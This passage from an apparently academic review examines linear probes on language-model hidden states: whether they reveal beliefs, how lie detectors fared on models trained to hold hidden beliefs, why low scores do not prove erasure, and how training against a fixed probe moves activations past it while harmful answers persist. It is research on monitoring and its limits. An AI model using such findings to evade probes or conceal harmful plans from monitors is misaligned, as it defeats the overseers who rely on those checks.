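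*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes these criteria. It argues that misrepresentation doesn't explain behaviour by itself, so it need not be a criterion, and that tying representation to one task makes the concept less general. The second objection has some merit, but a task-specific account is useful for comparing a model before and after RLHF because it can show differences between tasks that a general verdict would hide. For example, a tuned model might use information about political party when it continues a speech but not when it answers as an assistant.

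*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a less demanding view, on which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe is strong but incomplete evidence of representation. It would not establish belief, which most accounts also connect to reasoning and action.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the gap between a probe's output and a model's beliefs with an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. Reversing his predictions gives accurate forecasts, but he doesn't believe them. Similarly, a probe learns whatever transformation of the hidden states best predicts the researcher's labels. An output of 0.9 is the probe's estimate, and the model may have no corresponding degree of confidence.

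Herrmann and Levinstein argue that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence between related statements, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. They consider a separate condition for misrepresentation redundant.

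Bao and colleagues' work on negation bears on whether a model's representation of truth is coherent, and Du and colleagues' interventions on the truthfulness direction bear on whether the model uses it. Together they make it more plausible that some models represent truth in a belief-like way, but the studies used different models, and neither rules out that the representation tracks what is commonly believed rather than what is true.

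In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and used the models' written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Lie detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Claims about emotions or pain are even harder to support because of the labelling problem.

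### Why a low score does not prove erasure

A probe can fail because it had too few training examples. Suppose that two classes form round clouds in a space of $d$ dimensions, with averages that are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. A probe based on the difference between the averages of $n$ training examples, half from each class, separates new examples by about

$$d' \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 4d/n}}$$

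The term $4d/n$ comes from errors in estimating the two averages. The table gives the resulting AUC for 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states.

| True separation $\Delta$ | Best possible AUC | With 200 examples | With 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

If post-training halved the separation from 3.0 to 1.5, the score of a probe trained on 200 examples would fall from 0.75 to 0.57. With a small test set, a researcher could easily mistake this for erasure, although the best linear probe would still reach 0.86. The problem is usually less severe in real hidden states, which vary mostly along fewer dimensions. Plotting the score against the number of training examples helps reveal the problem, because if the curve is still rising, the probe needs more data.

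The information may also be at another layer or token, along a direction that has changed, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Harding cites work in which a nonlinear probe still predicted a property after researchers had removed every direction that linear probes could find.

A low score sometimes means the model never worked out the answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that probes for truth become much less reliable when judging a statement takes even a few steps. If the base model didn't work out the answer either, post-training can't have erased it.

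### Better evidence of erasure

A convincing case for erasure starts with a probe that works on the base model and fails on the tuned one, with enough data to rule out a modest remaining effect. The researcher should then refit probes at every layer and try several token positions, pooling methods, and nonlinear probes with suitable controls.

Rupa and Andy show that a low score from one probe does not establish that a model has lost the information. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, trains a model so that memorised passages and paraphrases look alike along the direction a probe uses. They applied it to the last token's hidden state in Pythia-70M, but new probes on hidden states averaged over all tokens still scored 0.91 to 0.96 in the middle layers. When they applied it to the averaged hidden states instead, a linear probe scored only 0.55 at layer 3, but the best nonlinear probe still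 scored 0.79.

Later layers can also rebuild what an intervention removes. Projecting out the probe's direction at layer 4 reduced the advantage for memorised passages at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the advantage had partly recovered by layer 6. Refitting the probe only at layer 4 would not have shown this recovery.

A model that never had the information is a better baseline for a probe's score than chance. Rupa and Andy trained a small transformer to memorise nine strings, then trained it to imitate a similar model that had not memorised them. The probability of recalling a string fell from 0.978 to 0.000026, about as low as in the model it imitated. A probe for memorisation still scored 0.922, compared with at most 0.661 in the model that had never memorised the strings.

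Attempts to recover the behaviour provide further evidence. One edited model recovered it after a single training step on the secret. This suggests the model had kept something useful, but fast recovery is persuasive only if a comparable model without the secret learns it more slowly. Rupa and Andy did not report how many steps such a model would need.

Only one of the interventions reduced both recall and the probe score to chance. It set the input vectors for the secret's characters to zero, which would also stop the model from recognising those characters in other text. Erasing specific information while leaving everything else intact is much harder.

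### When the probe becomes a training target

A probe stops being a separate measurement of the tuned model when developers train the model to improve the probe's score.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training against a fixed probe with training against a probe that is updated along the way. In one experiment, the researchers used a probe for harmfulness to fine-tune versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that readily answered harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the probe's loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the models' hidden states across the probe's boundary without changing their behaviour enough. Updating the probe after every training step made the answers much less harmful. The same approach with probes for dishonesty raised Qwen3-14B's honesty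 score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes. The new probes' AUC was 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, close to the 0.88–0.89 and 0.99 measured before this training. Both properties were therefore still decodable, but the AUC barely reflected the change in behaviour. Because the new probes classified labelled examples supplied by the researchers, their scores show that the models still distinguish such texts but do not establish that a probe would catch a model concealing its own harmful plans.

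A very low score also needs careful interpretation when the model has been trained on a probe. Rupa and Andy fitted a new probe to their aligned Pythia-70M, leaving out one passage at a time. At the last layer, the probe misclassified every left-out passage, giving an accuracy of 0%. They point out that reversing its answers gives 100%, and conclude that alignment had reversed the probe's direction without erasing the information.

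The arithmetic of leaving one passage out could produce the same result. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the difference between the hidden states of memorised passage $i$ and its paraphrase. Suppose that alignment makes these differences add up to zero over all $N$ pairs. A probe based on the average difference of every pair except pair $j$ then has weights

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\boldsymbol{\delta}_i = -\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}_j}{N-1}$$

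and the score of the left-out passage minus that of its paraphrase is

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}_j = -\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_j\|^2}{N-1} < 0$$

The left-out pair always comes out in the wrong order, even if memorised passages no longer share anything. Rupa and Andy used logistic regression and their alignment only approximates this condition, so the argument may not explain the whole effect. But in GPT-2 Medium, removing the two directions that best separated the classes, without any training, also gave only 6% accuracy. Testing the probe on memorised passages not used in the alignment would help settle whether the argument explains the whole effect.

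The small number of passages makes even high scores ambiguous. In a separate check on the aligned Pythia-70M, the best of six kinds of new probe reached 0.93, counting reversed answers as correct. This is level with the shuffled-label threshold of 0.929, which came from only one kind of probe, so the threshold for the best of six should be at least as high. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model retains the memorised information and no evidence that it has lost it. Before alignment, a larger set of 30 passages known to be in the training data gave a much clearer result, with a score of 0.965 compared with an average of 0.556 for shuffled labels. Testing the aligned model on a set of that size would be more informative.
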